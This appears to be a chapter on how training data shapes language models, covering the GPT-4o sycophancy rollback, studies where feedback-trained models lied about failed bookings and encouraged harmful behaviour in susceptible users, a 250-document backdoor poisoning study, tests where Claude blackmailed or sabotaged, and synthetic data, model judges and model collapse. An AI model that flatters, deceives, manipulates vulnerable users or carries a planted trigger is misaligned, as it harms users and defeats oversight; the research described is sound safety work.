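In a more public failure, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company had found such ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and added more recent data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings probably amplified the problem. The company published no experiment that removed one change at a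 time, so the ratings probably contributed but have not been shown to be the sole cause.

The update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal used in training, so it was poorly suited to revealing problems with those ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded positively. The company later called this the wrong decision.

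By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to give testers' impressions more weight and to let problems of personality or honesty block a release even when users' ratings looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

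### Models that single out susceptible users

The flattery in GPT-4o was easy to spot because so many people saw it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how a model could learn to behave badly toward only a few of its users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. They repeated the training several times, each time using ratings of the latest version's answers.

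In one setting, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool always returned an error that the users couldn't see. They disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and rewarded it for agreeing, so it learned to encourage them.

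The researchers then made only some of the therapy users respond this way. These users' background information suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent and rated answers sensibly. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving the rest appropriate advice.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why training favours this. Suppose sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 60 percent of all users. Harmful encouragement gets one from 90 percent of the susceptible users but only 10 percent of the others. The average approval is then

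- 60 percent if the model always gives sound advice;
- 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 10 = 11.6 percent if it always encourages harm;
- 0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 60 = 60.6 percent if it encourages harm only in susceptible users.

Targeting wins by 0.6 percentage points. A company that looked only at average approval would see a slight improvement.

Standard public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not reveal the harmful behaviour either, as the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored the same as before training. Mixing in ordinary safety data improved test scores without removing much of the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up three quarters of the total. The researchers also had another model screen out harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them,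 which was harder for the screening model to detect.

The experiment involved no real users, and the researchers designed the simulated ones to reward bad behaviour. It shows that a model can find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common they are or how often they would give a thumbs-up to harmful advice. The researchers found similar behaviour when they trained larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. Meta's later test used real people, and the most visible change, a more cheerful tone, was far milder. Meta also rewarded its model separately for helpfulness and safety, while the basic simulation rewarded only approval.

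### Deliberate contamination

Anyone can post on the public web, so an attacker could plant text there in the hope that a developer will train on it. A study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a small, roughly constant number of documents was enough for an attack. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would mean millions of documents for a large model.

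Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and to behave normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

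The result covers one harmless behaviour in fairly small models. The largest was trained on 260 billion tokens, less than 3 percent of what OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. In a separate fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues taught a model to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present, and the number of planted examples again mattered more than their share of the data. That experiment does not show that 250 web pages could teach a model to do this.

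The models in the main experiment also had no post-training, and post-training might weaken a planted behaviour. When the researchers continued pretraining other models on clean text, a similar attack gradually became less effective. Anthropic also thinks attackers find it harder to get their documents into a developer's dataset than to write enough of them. But if 250 documents can be enough, a developer can't rely on the size of its dataset for protection.

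### Consent and the people who read the chats

WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations before they started. On commercial chatbots, consent usually depends on a setting. OpenAI lets people opt out of having their ChatGPT conversations used to improve its models. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic has human reviewers read the chats of people who have opted in, and that the company says it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini shows a notice that humans review some saved chats. Meta told Fortune (2025) that it limits the personal information its contractors see, but lets them see some of it for personalisation work.

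These settings also affect whose chats are in the data. An opt-out system includes people who never noticed the setting, while an opt-in system includes only people willing to share. People who discuss confidential matters have the most reason to refuse under either system, so the data probably contains too little of their work.

Many users don't expect another person to read what they write. In September 2026, Cox revealed that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations for a project called Project Lily. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the person seems to want, and rates and criticises several possible replies. Internal documents show that one aim is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Having contractors rate the replies instead of users avoids rewarding an answer just because it pleased the person who asked.

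The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what the chatbot remembers about the user, which can include where the person lives and what they have asked about before. OpenAI says a model called Privacy Filter removes personal details first, but acknowledges that the filter can miss some. In some of the prompts Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT not to share the conversation.

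When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company didn't answer, but it pointed to a help page after the story was published. Constantin argues that removing names isn't enough in Europe. In a September 2025 case that did not involve OpenAI, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that before passing on people's data, an organisation must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient can't identify them.

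## Models as writers and graders of training data

A developer with a capable model can have it write questions, answer them and grade the answers, without needing users' consent and with few people to pay, but the model's blind spots can affect every step. The reliability of the data therefore depends heavily on how the developer checks it. A program that runs code or compares a number with a known answer catches mistakes regardless of their source, but a second model used as a grader may make the same mistakes as the first.

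### Self-Instruct: 52,000 tasks from 175

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, built an early production line around GPT-3, a model that had only been through pretraining. It worked in six steps:

1. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with one example. These were the seed material.
2. A program showed GPT-3 eight tasks from the collection, six by people and two by GPT-3 itself, and GPT-3 wrote new ones.
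3. GPT-3 wrote an input for each new task that needed one, and then an answer.
4. The program dropped any task whose wording was too close to an earlier one.
5. Simple rules removed other bad items, such as tasks about images, which GPT-3 couldn't see, and answers that only repeated the input.
6. The remaining tasks joined the collection, and the cycle started again.

This produced 52,445 tasks with 82,439 examples. The researchers had to correct the third step because GPT-3 usually wrote sentences without errors when the task was to spot grammatical errors. For tasks with a fixed set of labels, they had GPT-3 choose the label first and then write a sentence to fit it.

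The duplicate check used a score from 0 to 1, based on the longest sequence of words that two tasks share in the same order. The program kept a new task only if it scored below 0.7 against every earlier one. "Write a poem about the moon" scores 0.83 against "Write a poem about the sea", so the program would drop it. "Compose verses describing the ocean" scores only 0.18 and would stay, although it asks for nearly the same poem. Newer pipelines often compare meanings instead of words.

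The process had no step for grading the answers. One of the researchers checked 200 examples by hand and found that the task made sense in 92 percent, but the answer was acceptable in only 58 percent. The task, input and answer were all sound in 54 percent.

Training GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on 119 unfamiliar language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9. An early InstructGPT model, trained on data from people, scored 40.8. The original GPT-3 mostly produced irrelevant or repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have, so even a wrong answer in the right format was useful for training. The gains nearly levelled off after 16,000 tasks. Having a stronger model rewrite all the answers improved the result by another 10 percent, so by that point better answers helped more than extra tasks.

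### Harder questions and a grading step

In *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) describe a more recent method of producing training data. It starts with a large public collection of invented characters, such as specialists in medicine, engineering or law. GPT-4o reads one character description and writes a difficult question to suit it, such as how sanctions and oil prices affected Russia's economy in 2015. The researchers use each character only once, to limit repetition, and filter out questions that are unsafe, easy or uninformative.

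GPT-4o then writes several answers to each question, and a public reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes a demonstration, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair. The collection has 30,000 of each, and its answers average about 5,300 characters, compared with about 19 words in Self-Instruct.

The difficulty of the questions greatly affected the trained model's performance. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B, a small public model, on 10,000 of the examples and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of a fixed reference model. Llama-3-8B won 31 percent of these comparisons, after correcting for answer length. When a model had rewritten the training questions to be easier, it won only 22 to 24 percent.

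Which model wrote the answers mattered even more. When Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote them instead of GPT-4o, the figure fell to under 15 percent. The reward model can only pick the best of the answers it is given, and a weaker model may not write a good answer to a hard question.

### Written principles in place of human labels

The preferences that train a reward model can come from a model. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be less harmful without any human labels about harm. The developers wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. A model used the principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers, and later to choose the better of two answers. Its choices then trained a reward model, as human choices would. People still supplied the judgements about helpfulness.

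The developers wanted to find out whether AI systems could help supervise other AI systems. They also wanted an assistant that explained its objections to a harmful request instead of dodging it. Written principles are also easier to inspect than tens of thousands of preference labels, which nobody can read through and reduce to a rule. To change the rule, a developer can edit the list of principles and run the model again, without hiring people to relabel the data.

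The principles don't determine how the judge applies them, though. Suppose one principle is to prefer the answer less likely to help someone cause harm, and a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. A full answer protects most people who ask, but it could also help a poisoner. The judge has to weigh the benefit against the risk, and the principles don't describe how it tends to do that.

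### Position, length and familiar style

Model judges also have biases unrelated to the principles. Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues (2025), who trained models to grade Russian text, warn in *Eye of Judgement* that such judges can favour an answer because of its position or length.

Developers can largely cancel out a model judge's position bias by collecting repeated votes and randomizing the order of the answers each time. Suppose a judge picks answer A 80 percent of the time when A comes first, but 50 percent of the time when A comes second. If A always came first, repeated votes would make it look like a clear winner. With random ordering, A wins about 65 percent of the votes, which is a modest preference.

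Randomizing the order of answers does not correct for a grader's preference for longer ones. Yin and colleagues' results show how much length can matter. They compared a model trained on PiKa with one trained on Magpie-Pro, a rival collection of 300,000 model-written examples. The Magpie-Pro model's answers were about 28 percent longer. The table gives each model's win rate against a reference model, followed in brackets by the rate after a statistical correction for length.

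| Judge | Trained on PiKa | Trained on Magpie-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.6 percent (32.8) | 28.6 percent (24.1) |
| GPT-5 | 19.0 percent (19.3) | 14.6 percent (9.5) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27.6 percent (29.0) | 28.5 percent (20.2) |

With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, Magpie-Pro wins narrowly before the length correction and loses clearly after it. The correction may go too far, since covering more makes some long answers better. The reward model that selected PiKa's answers favored long answers only slightly, choosing the longest of five 31 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

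Model judges can also favour text that resembles their own. GPT-4o wrote PiKa's answers and was also the main judge of the models trained on them. Those models kept their lead when GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-mini judged them, but OpenAI made all three judges, so they may have similar biases.

Tests with fixed answers avoid this problem, and the PiKa model did less well on them. All three judges preferred it to Meta's own assistant version of Llama-3-8B, but it scored 53 percent against 72 percent for Meta's version on a set of school maths problems, and 63 against 68 on a broad test of knowledge. A developer who looked only at the judges' verdicts would have missed these lower scores. Yin and colleagues point out that PiKa contains little mathematics.

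### Where a model's labels match people's

*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) did much to popularise the use of models as annotators. It compared ChatGPT with Mechanical Turk workers on 6,183 tweets and news articles, with tasks that included identifying a text's topic and position. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on average, and each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the workers' price. ChatGPT's labels also agreed with one another more than trained annotators' labels did, though labels can agree and still be wrong.

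*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can take a person's place in a group of labellers. The researchers started with people who had labelled the same items, replaced one person at a time with a model, and measured whether agreement within the group changed. For film ratings, the swap made no meaningful difference. For political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, the researchers could not show that the model was equivalent to a person, though this does not prove that it was worse. The film result is little evidence of accuracy, because people's tastes in films vary so much that many different sets of ratings would blend in.

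Grading long answers is harder than sorting tweets. Martynov and colleagues had experts score models' Russian answers on detailed criteria, usually as 0, 1 or 2, and then compared these scores with those of model judges. The best judge, GPT-4o, had a correlation of 0.67 with the experts, and DeepSeek-R1 had 0.65. Such judges can usually separate a good answer from a poor one, but they can't reliably replace an expert when answers are close in quality. Newer models may do better, but some of the gap comes from disagreements among the experts, which a better judge can't remove.

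Combining several models helps in the same way as combining crowdworkers, provided their mistakes differ. Liu and Hou (2026), in *Aggregating Crowd of LLMs for Cost-Effective Data Annotation*, had 12 small models label 12,277 passages from scientific abstracts as background, purpose, method, finding or other. They report that the combined labels came close to GPT-4's accuracy at about 3 percent of its cost. But on this dataset they used GPT-4's labels as the answer key, so the result measures how well the small models imitate GPT-4. If GPT-4 mislabeled a passage, a small model that labeled it correctly was marked wrong. On a second dataset, which included crowdworkers' labels, combining people and models worked better than using either alone, which makes sense if people and models tend to make different mistakes.

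More models can't supply information that isn't in the text, such as how the chatbot users in Ma and colleagues' study felt.

### Checks that don't depend on who wrote the answer

For some tasks, a developer doesn't need judges because a computer can run a program on test inputs, compare a final number with the known answer, or check a mathematical proof line by line. A correct program passes its tests whether an expert, a student or a model wrote it, so a developer can let a weak model make many attempts and keep the few that pass, as the Olmo 3 team did with programming solutions.

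The check has to be reliable because it determines what the next model learns. Suppose the task is to find the median of a list of numbers, and a program sorts the list and returns the middle number. That works for lists of odd length, but for lists of even length the program should average the two middle numbers. If every test uses a list of odd length, the faulty program passes and becomes a training example for the next model.

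Weak tests do the most damage on hard problems, where few of a model's attempts are correct. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 10 percent of wrong ones. If 20 of 100 attempts are correct, about 28 pass, and 29 percent of those are wrong. If only 2 are correct, about 12 pass, and 83 percent of those are wrong. Tests that accept only 1 percent of wrong programs would reduce that 83 percent to about a third. Hard problems therefore need much stricter tests, but the model that writes the tests may overlook the same cases as the model that writes the programs.

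Training that checks only final answers can reward invalid methods, such as crossing out the two sixes in 16/64 to get the correct answer, 1/4. The answer key can also be wrong, as it was for many questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

Proof checkers such as Lean, a programming language for mathematics, come closest to closing these gaps because they verify every step. But the statement they verify may not be the one its writer intended. If a model translates a problem into Lean and accidentally requires a number to be both even and odd, any conclusion follows, and Lean will correctly accept a useless proof. A person or another model still has to check that the statement matches the intended problem.

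Most requests to an assistant can't be checked this way. No program can verify that a condolence letter is tactful, so model-written data on such subjects still depends on a judge.

### How experts' instructions differ from models'

Model-written questions may not resemble the ones people ask, even when every answer is correct. Martynov and colleagues' Russian test set contains 2,100 instructions that experts wrote without copying from the internet or books. To train their judges, the researchers had three models write 78,000 instructions for many of the same kinds of task, and kept 26,000 after removing near-duplicates and text with too little Russian.

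Average instruction length is similar in the two sets, at 762 characters for the experts and 867 for the models, but there are large differences between tasks.

| Task | Average length, experts | Average length, models |
|---|---|---|
| Write a literary text | 75 characters | 906 characters |
| Write a scientific text | 128 characters | 948 characters |
| Summarise a text | 3,297 characters | 955 characters |
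| Analyse a text | 4,319 characters | 1,231 characters |

For writing tasks, experts gave one-line requests, while the models set out detailed requirements. For tasks based on an existing text, experts supplied long texts and the models supplied short ones. A model trained only on the model-written tasks would get little practice with the vague requests and long documents that real users bring.

The models' instructions contained fewer spelling mistakes than the experts'. On literary tasks, the models' instructions repeated one another's phrases more often, although repetition is also more likely in a larger collection. Martynov and colleagues say that removing duplicates made the models' set more varied, but by their own measure it became less varied. The average distance in meaning between two instructions fell from 0.380 to 0.349, compared with 0.374 for the experts' set. Using several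 models can add variety, though Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, found that even the output of a mix of models from different companies was less varied than people's YouTube comments.

Martynov and colleagues did not train a model on each set, so their comparison shows how the instructions differ but not how much the difference would affect an assistant.

### Rewriting web pages for pretraining

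Models can also rewrite text that people have written. Developers do this on a huge scale for pretraining because they have already used much of the good text on the web. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, tested which choices matter when doing this. They had models rewrite web pages in various ways, trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on an equal mix of rewritten and original text, and averaged its scores on 12 tests. A model trained only on a well-filtered web collection scored 13.8.

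The instruction given to the rewriting model made the most difference. With the same small rewriter, the average score ranged from 11.8 when the model extracted knowledge into textbook-like passages to 15.3 when it turned each page into a maths problem with a worked solution. Rewriting pages as tables, tutorials or lists of questions and answers also gave higher scores than the web collection.

Using a larger model to rewrite the text hardly helped. For the maths problems, a rewriter with 1 billion parameters led to a score of 15.3, and one with 27 billion led to 14.8. One with 270 million did worse, at 13.8. The pattern was much the same when the researchers trained a model five times as large on the rewritten text.

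This seems to contradict Yin and colleagues, who found that a weaker writer ruined the result. The likely explanation is that a rewriter is given the facts, while a model answering an expert question has to supply them itself. Niklaus and colleagues also found an exception among their own instructions. An instruction to plan before writing worked better with a 4-billion-parameter rewriter than with a 1-billion-parameter one.

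The choice of rewriting model mattered, even though its size did not. Among six models of similar size, SmolLM2 gave the best results despite often failing to follow instructions. In a sample of 1,000 maths problems, only 68 percent of SmolLM2's items had a complete solution, compared with all of Qwen 3's. But 115 of Qwen 3's items began with the same text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. The researchers concluded that variety matters more than tidy formatting. SmolLM2's own training had also included rewriting, so variety may not fully explain its results.

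SmolLM2 was used to make FinePhrase, a public collection of 486 billion tokens. The work took about 14,700 hours of computing on a single high-end chip, which would cost roughly $37,000 at an assumed $2.50 an hour. REWIRE, an earlier collection of 400 billion tokens, took about 352,000 hours because it used a model with 70 billion parameters.

Rewritten text worked better when mixed with ordinary web pages than on its own. Training on tutorials alone gave a score of 12.3, compared with 14.3 for the mix. Models trained on rewritten text also did slightly worse on tests of everyday reasoning. Their largest gains were in reading comprehension and factual knowledge, where the test questions are much like those in the rewritten pages, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the format. The largest model the researchers trained on rewritten text had 6.2 billion parameters, far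 fewer than a leading commercial model.

### Teaching conduct with model-written text

Anthropic has also used model-written text to change how its models behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem the company found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests that gave the model a goal and an unethical way to reach it, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, whereas in these tests the model could use software tools.

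Claude wrote tens of thousands of similar situations, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. Training on these transcripts barely helped, but training on answers in which the assistant explained its ethical reasoning worked far better. To get these explanations, the researchers added instructions while Claude wrote the answers, then removed the instructions before training.

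| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22 percent |
| Situations like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15 percent |
| Similar situations, with ethical reasoning | About 29 million tokens | About 3 percent |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1 percent |
| Advice to users with ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1 percent |

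The advice in the last row is the most interesting case because it differs so much from the tests. A user describes a situation where breaking a rule or avoiding oversight would achieve a reasonable goal, and the assistant helps them think it through. The assistant faces no dilemma of its own and has no tools to misuse.

To make this data, the researchers divided Claude's constitution, which now describes in detail how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, into sections. Claude drafted a user's question for each situation, improved the question and wrote an answer. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit that section. Without this rewrite, the rate of misconduct was 19 percent. When Claude skipped only the step of improving the question, the rate was 2 percent, which is higher than with the full process, but the difference could be chance.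 The rewrite also puts Claude's own reading of the constitution into the data, and possibly other traits that nobody intended to pass on.

In a separate experiment, training on both documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. In one test, Claude behaved worse when the assistant in the scenario had a different name, which fits that explanation.

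Training on situations like the tests lowered misconduct in those tests but not in a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best. The same thing happened with a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Anthropic trained it on test-like situations, its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. A developer that trains on situations like its own tests may therefore stop detecting misconduct that it hasn't fixed.

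In a separate project on automating this kind of training, Anthropic cautioned that evaluations like this audit are only proxies for real-world misconduct. The experiments with advice and stories also used older Claude models. The model trained on advice did well in the three tests and the audit, but that is weak evidence about what a model will do in a situation unlike both its training data and the audit.

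## What a model takes over from the model that taught it

Researchers call a model that writes training data for another model the teacher, and the model that learns from that data the student. Developers use a teacher to pass on a skill, such as solving equations. But the student may also repeat the teacher's mistakes, miss rare things that the teacher left out, copy the teacher's confident manner without gaining the teacher's knowledge, and pick up preferences that no reader could find in the data. Checking the data one item at a time reveals little of this, because each item can look fine.

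### Rare cases disappear first

A model trained on another model's output can lose rare words, because any finite sample leaves something out. Suppose one word in a million in human text is "jackdaw", and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a million words. The chance that "jackdaw" doesn't appear at all is 37 percent. If it doesn't, a student that learns only from this text will never use the word, and neither will any model trained on the student's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. The models first lose rare cases, and later their output narrows until it hardly resembles the original data.

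A normal distribution, or bell curve, loses its extremes in the same way when it is repeatedly refitted to its own samples, and the loss can be calculated exactly. The curve has a mean and a variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. In each round, we draw n numbers from the current curve and use their mean and variance to fit the next one.

Each fit slightly underestimates the variance. Distances from the true mean would give the right answer on average, but the fit has to use the sample's own mean, which lies closer to the sampled numbers. The sample mean misses the true mean by an average squared distance of variance / n, so

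expected variance after one round = variance × (1 − 1/n)

expected variance after k rounds = variance × (1 − 1/n)^k.

With n = 100, 99 percent of the variance is left after one round, 90 percent after ten and about 37 percent after 100.

Statisticians often correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n when they calculate the variance. The expected variance then stays constant, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in any single run still falls to zero. For example, if the variance rises or falls by 50 percent each round with equal probability, its expected value never changes, but one rise and one fall leave it at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original value. After many rounds, the variance has shrunk in nearly every run, and a few runs with very large variances keep the average constant.

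In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found that the number of training rounds before a normal distribution collapses grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples drawn in each round. A word that appears 1,000 times in the original data has at least a 63 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, while a word that appears five times is only guaranteed that chance for five rounds. Sampling alone would therefore be very slow to remove common words from a model trained on trillions of tokens. Real models also make fitting errors, which these calculations mostly leave out.

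Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real articles, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, rose from 20 to 28. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original articles in each round, performance fell only slightly. Without the original articles, the text could become absurd. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

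The researchers generated text with a method that searches for highly probable wording, which probably made rare phrases disappear faster. In later experiments, another group also found that error rose faster when models sampled less randomly.

### Adding new data to the old

In their main experiment, Shumailov and colleagues discarded the original data after the first round, which a developer has no reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the data with adding to it. The researchers trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each generation of models write a new set of the same size. The models' error on real TinyStories rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept all the stories.

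In another test, each generation trained on a growing dataset written entirely by the previous model. Error still rose, though more slowly, so the larger amount of data does not explain the difference.

A simpler statistical model shows why. If each generation's data replaces the previous data, each generation adds one unit of error, and the total, 1 + 1 + 1 + ..., grows without limit. If the data accumulates, generation i supplies only 1/i of it and adds about 1/i² units of error, so the total, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., never exceeds about 1.64. For the growing but wholly synthetic dataset, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows slowly but without limit.

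Even so, keeping the old data may not protect rare cases. Error was averaged over all the text, and that average hardly changes if a model gets worse only on unusual material. The original stories also had little unusual material to lose, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written them in deliberately simple language. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, the models trained on all the accumulated data still varied major features such as gender, but they seemed to stop producing details such as glasses.

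Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, raised a different objection. They proved for a simple kind of model that if even 1 percent of the training data is synthetic, adding more data eventually stops helping. Experiments with language models the size of GPT-2 supported the theory. In the simplest version, with plenty of data, the error that remains is about

p² × D,

where p is the synthetic share and D measures how far the synthetic data departs from the real data. At a share of 50 percent, a quarter of D remains. At 1 percent, only a ten-thousandth remains. So a tiny synthetic share can stop progress in theory and still do very little damage.

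The dispute is partly about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues mean that extra data stops helping, so their results can both be right. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic assumptions, such as deleting the old data, but that the threat to rare cases is real. Schaeffer was also a lead author of the study that defended accumulation, so they are not neutral.

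By 2026 the disagreement had narrowed. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still describes collapse as inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data. But in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, Turgeman and Tirer (2026) proved that a repeatedly fitted normal distribution approaches the true one if the data accumulates and a fixed share of each new batch is real. This holds however small that share is, even if nobody can tell which items are real. With no new real data, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of the original, where n is the size of the first sample. For a first sample of 100, that is 98 percent.

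This result is compatible with the proof of strong collapse because the two proofs make different assumptions about the teacher. In Dohmatob and colleagues' theory, the synthetic data always contains the same error, whereas in Turgeman and Tirer's, each new fit brings the teacher closer to the truth, so its data improves too. The improvement becomes very slow when most of each batch is synthetic, which gives developers a reason to identify and remove synthetic text even if collapse isn't a danger. The guarantee also has limits, since *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs artificial cases in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast even though the data accumulates.

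Developers use synthetic text on a large scale. Niklaus and colleagues report that the developers of Nemotron-CC, a pretraining collection, used models to rephrase two trillion tokens. Niklaus and colleagues' own models did best on a mix of rewritten and original pages. This result shows that one round of synthetic data can help, but it provides little evidence about what happens after ten rounds.

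A model can miss unusual material in a single round, too. When Tripto and colleagues had one model write comments on a video game trailer, the comments covered common themes such as the trailer's quality but missed others. A mix of models, prompted with the topics people had discussed, also produced niche references such as the game's catchphrase, "winner winner chicken dinner".

### Copying the manner without the knowledge

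In early 2023, several groups trained small public models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on conversations that people had posted online. Crowdworkers compared answers to 255 prompts and rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

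The results were very different on tests with known answers. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data from ChatGPT | Student with 7 billion parameters | Student with 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

Training on general conversations made the students worse at factual questions but very good at sounding like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student did too 81 percent of the time, up from 13 percent before this training. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. Asked about two methods of reinforcement learning, the student wrote a completely wrong comparison with a neat introduction, four bullet points and a summary.

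Crowdworkers tend to trust a confident tone, so they were poor judges of answers that sounded confident but were wrong. GPT-4 showed the same pattern as a judge. The student models also copied something useful, since they produced less toxic text than before they were trained on the teacher's output.

A student model copies its teacher's style more easily than its knowledge because the style appears in every example. The student trains on thousands of answers with an introduction and a list, but perhaps only one that names the singer of a particular song. The bottom row of the table shows that imitation can work when the training data closely matches the test. Gudibande and colleagues found that starting with a larger model helped more than adding conversations to the training data.

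Training on reasoning traces, which include the steps that lead to an answer, has since overturned the more pessimistic part of the earlier conclusion, that imitation did little for programming and problem-solving. Training on the traces in the OpenThoughts collection made a small model much better at both. From a trace, the student model can learn how to break up a problem, test an idea and correct a mistake, and it can then use those methods on new problems. The newer students also started from better models and had far more text to learn from, so the traces alone may not explain the whole improvement.

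The warning about style still applies, since model judges favoured the student trained on PiKa despite its lower scores on tests with fixed answers.

### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

A student can also pick up a trait from data that has nothing to do with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

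1. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, for example wolves, and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student 50 questions along the lines of "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

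The original model, Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers, and the student mentioned them in up to 50.4 percent. The numbers contain no reference to wolves, so a person or program searching the data for wolves would find nothing. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), the original study also found that computer code and reasoning traces could carry traits.

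Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the teacher and student sharing a starting model. A much simplified example shows how this could work. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, both starting at 0. Its choice of numbers depends on a + b, and its liking for wolves depends on a alone. The developer gives the teacher a liking for wolves by raising a to 1, which also changes its numbers. The student starts with both parameters at 0 and trains to match those numbers. Because a and b affect the numbers equally, training raises both to 0.5. The student's numbers now match the teacher's, and it has acquired half of the teacher's liking for wolves.

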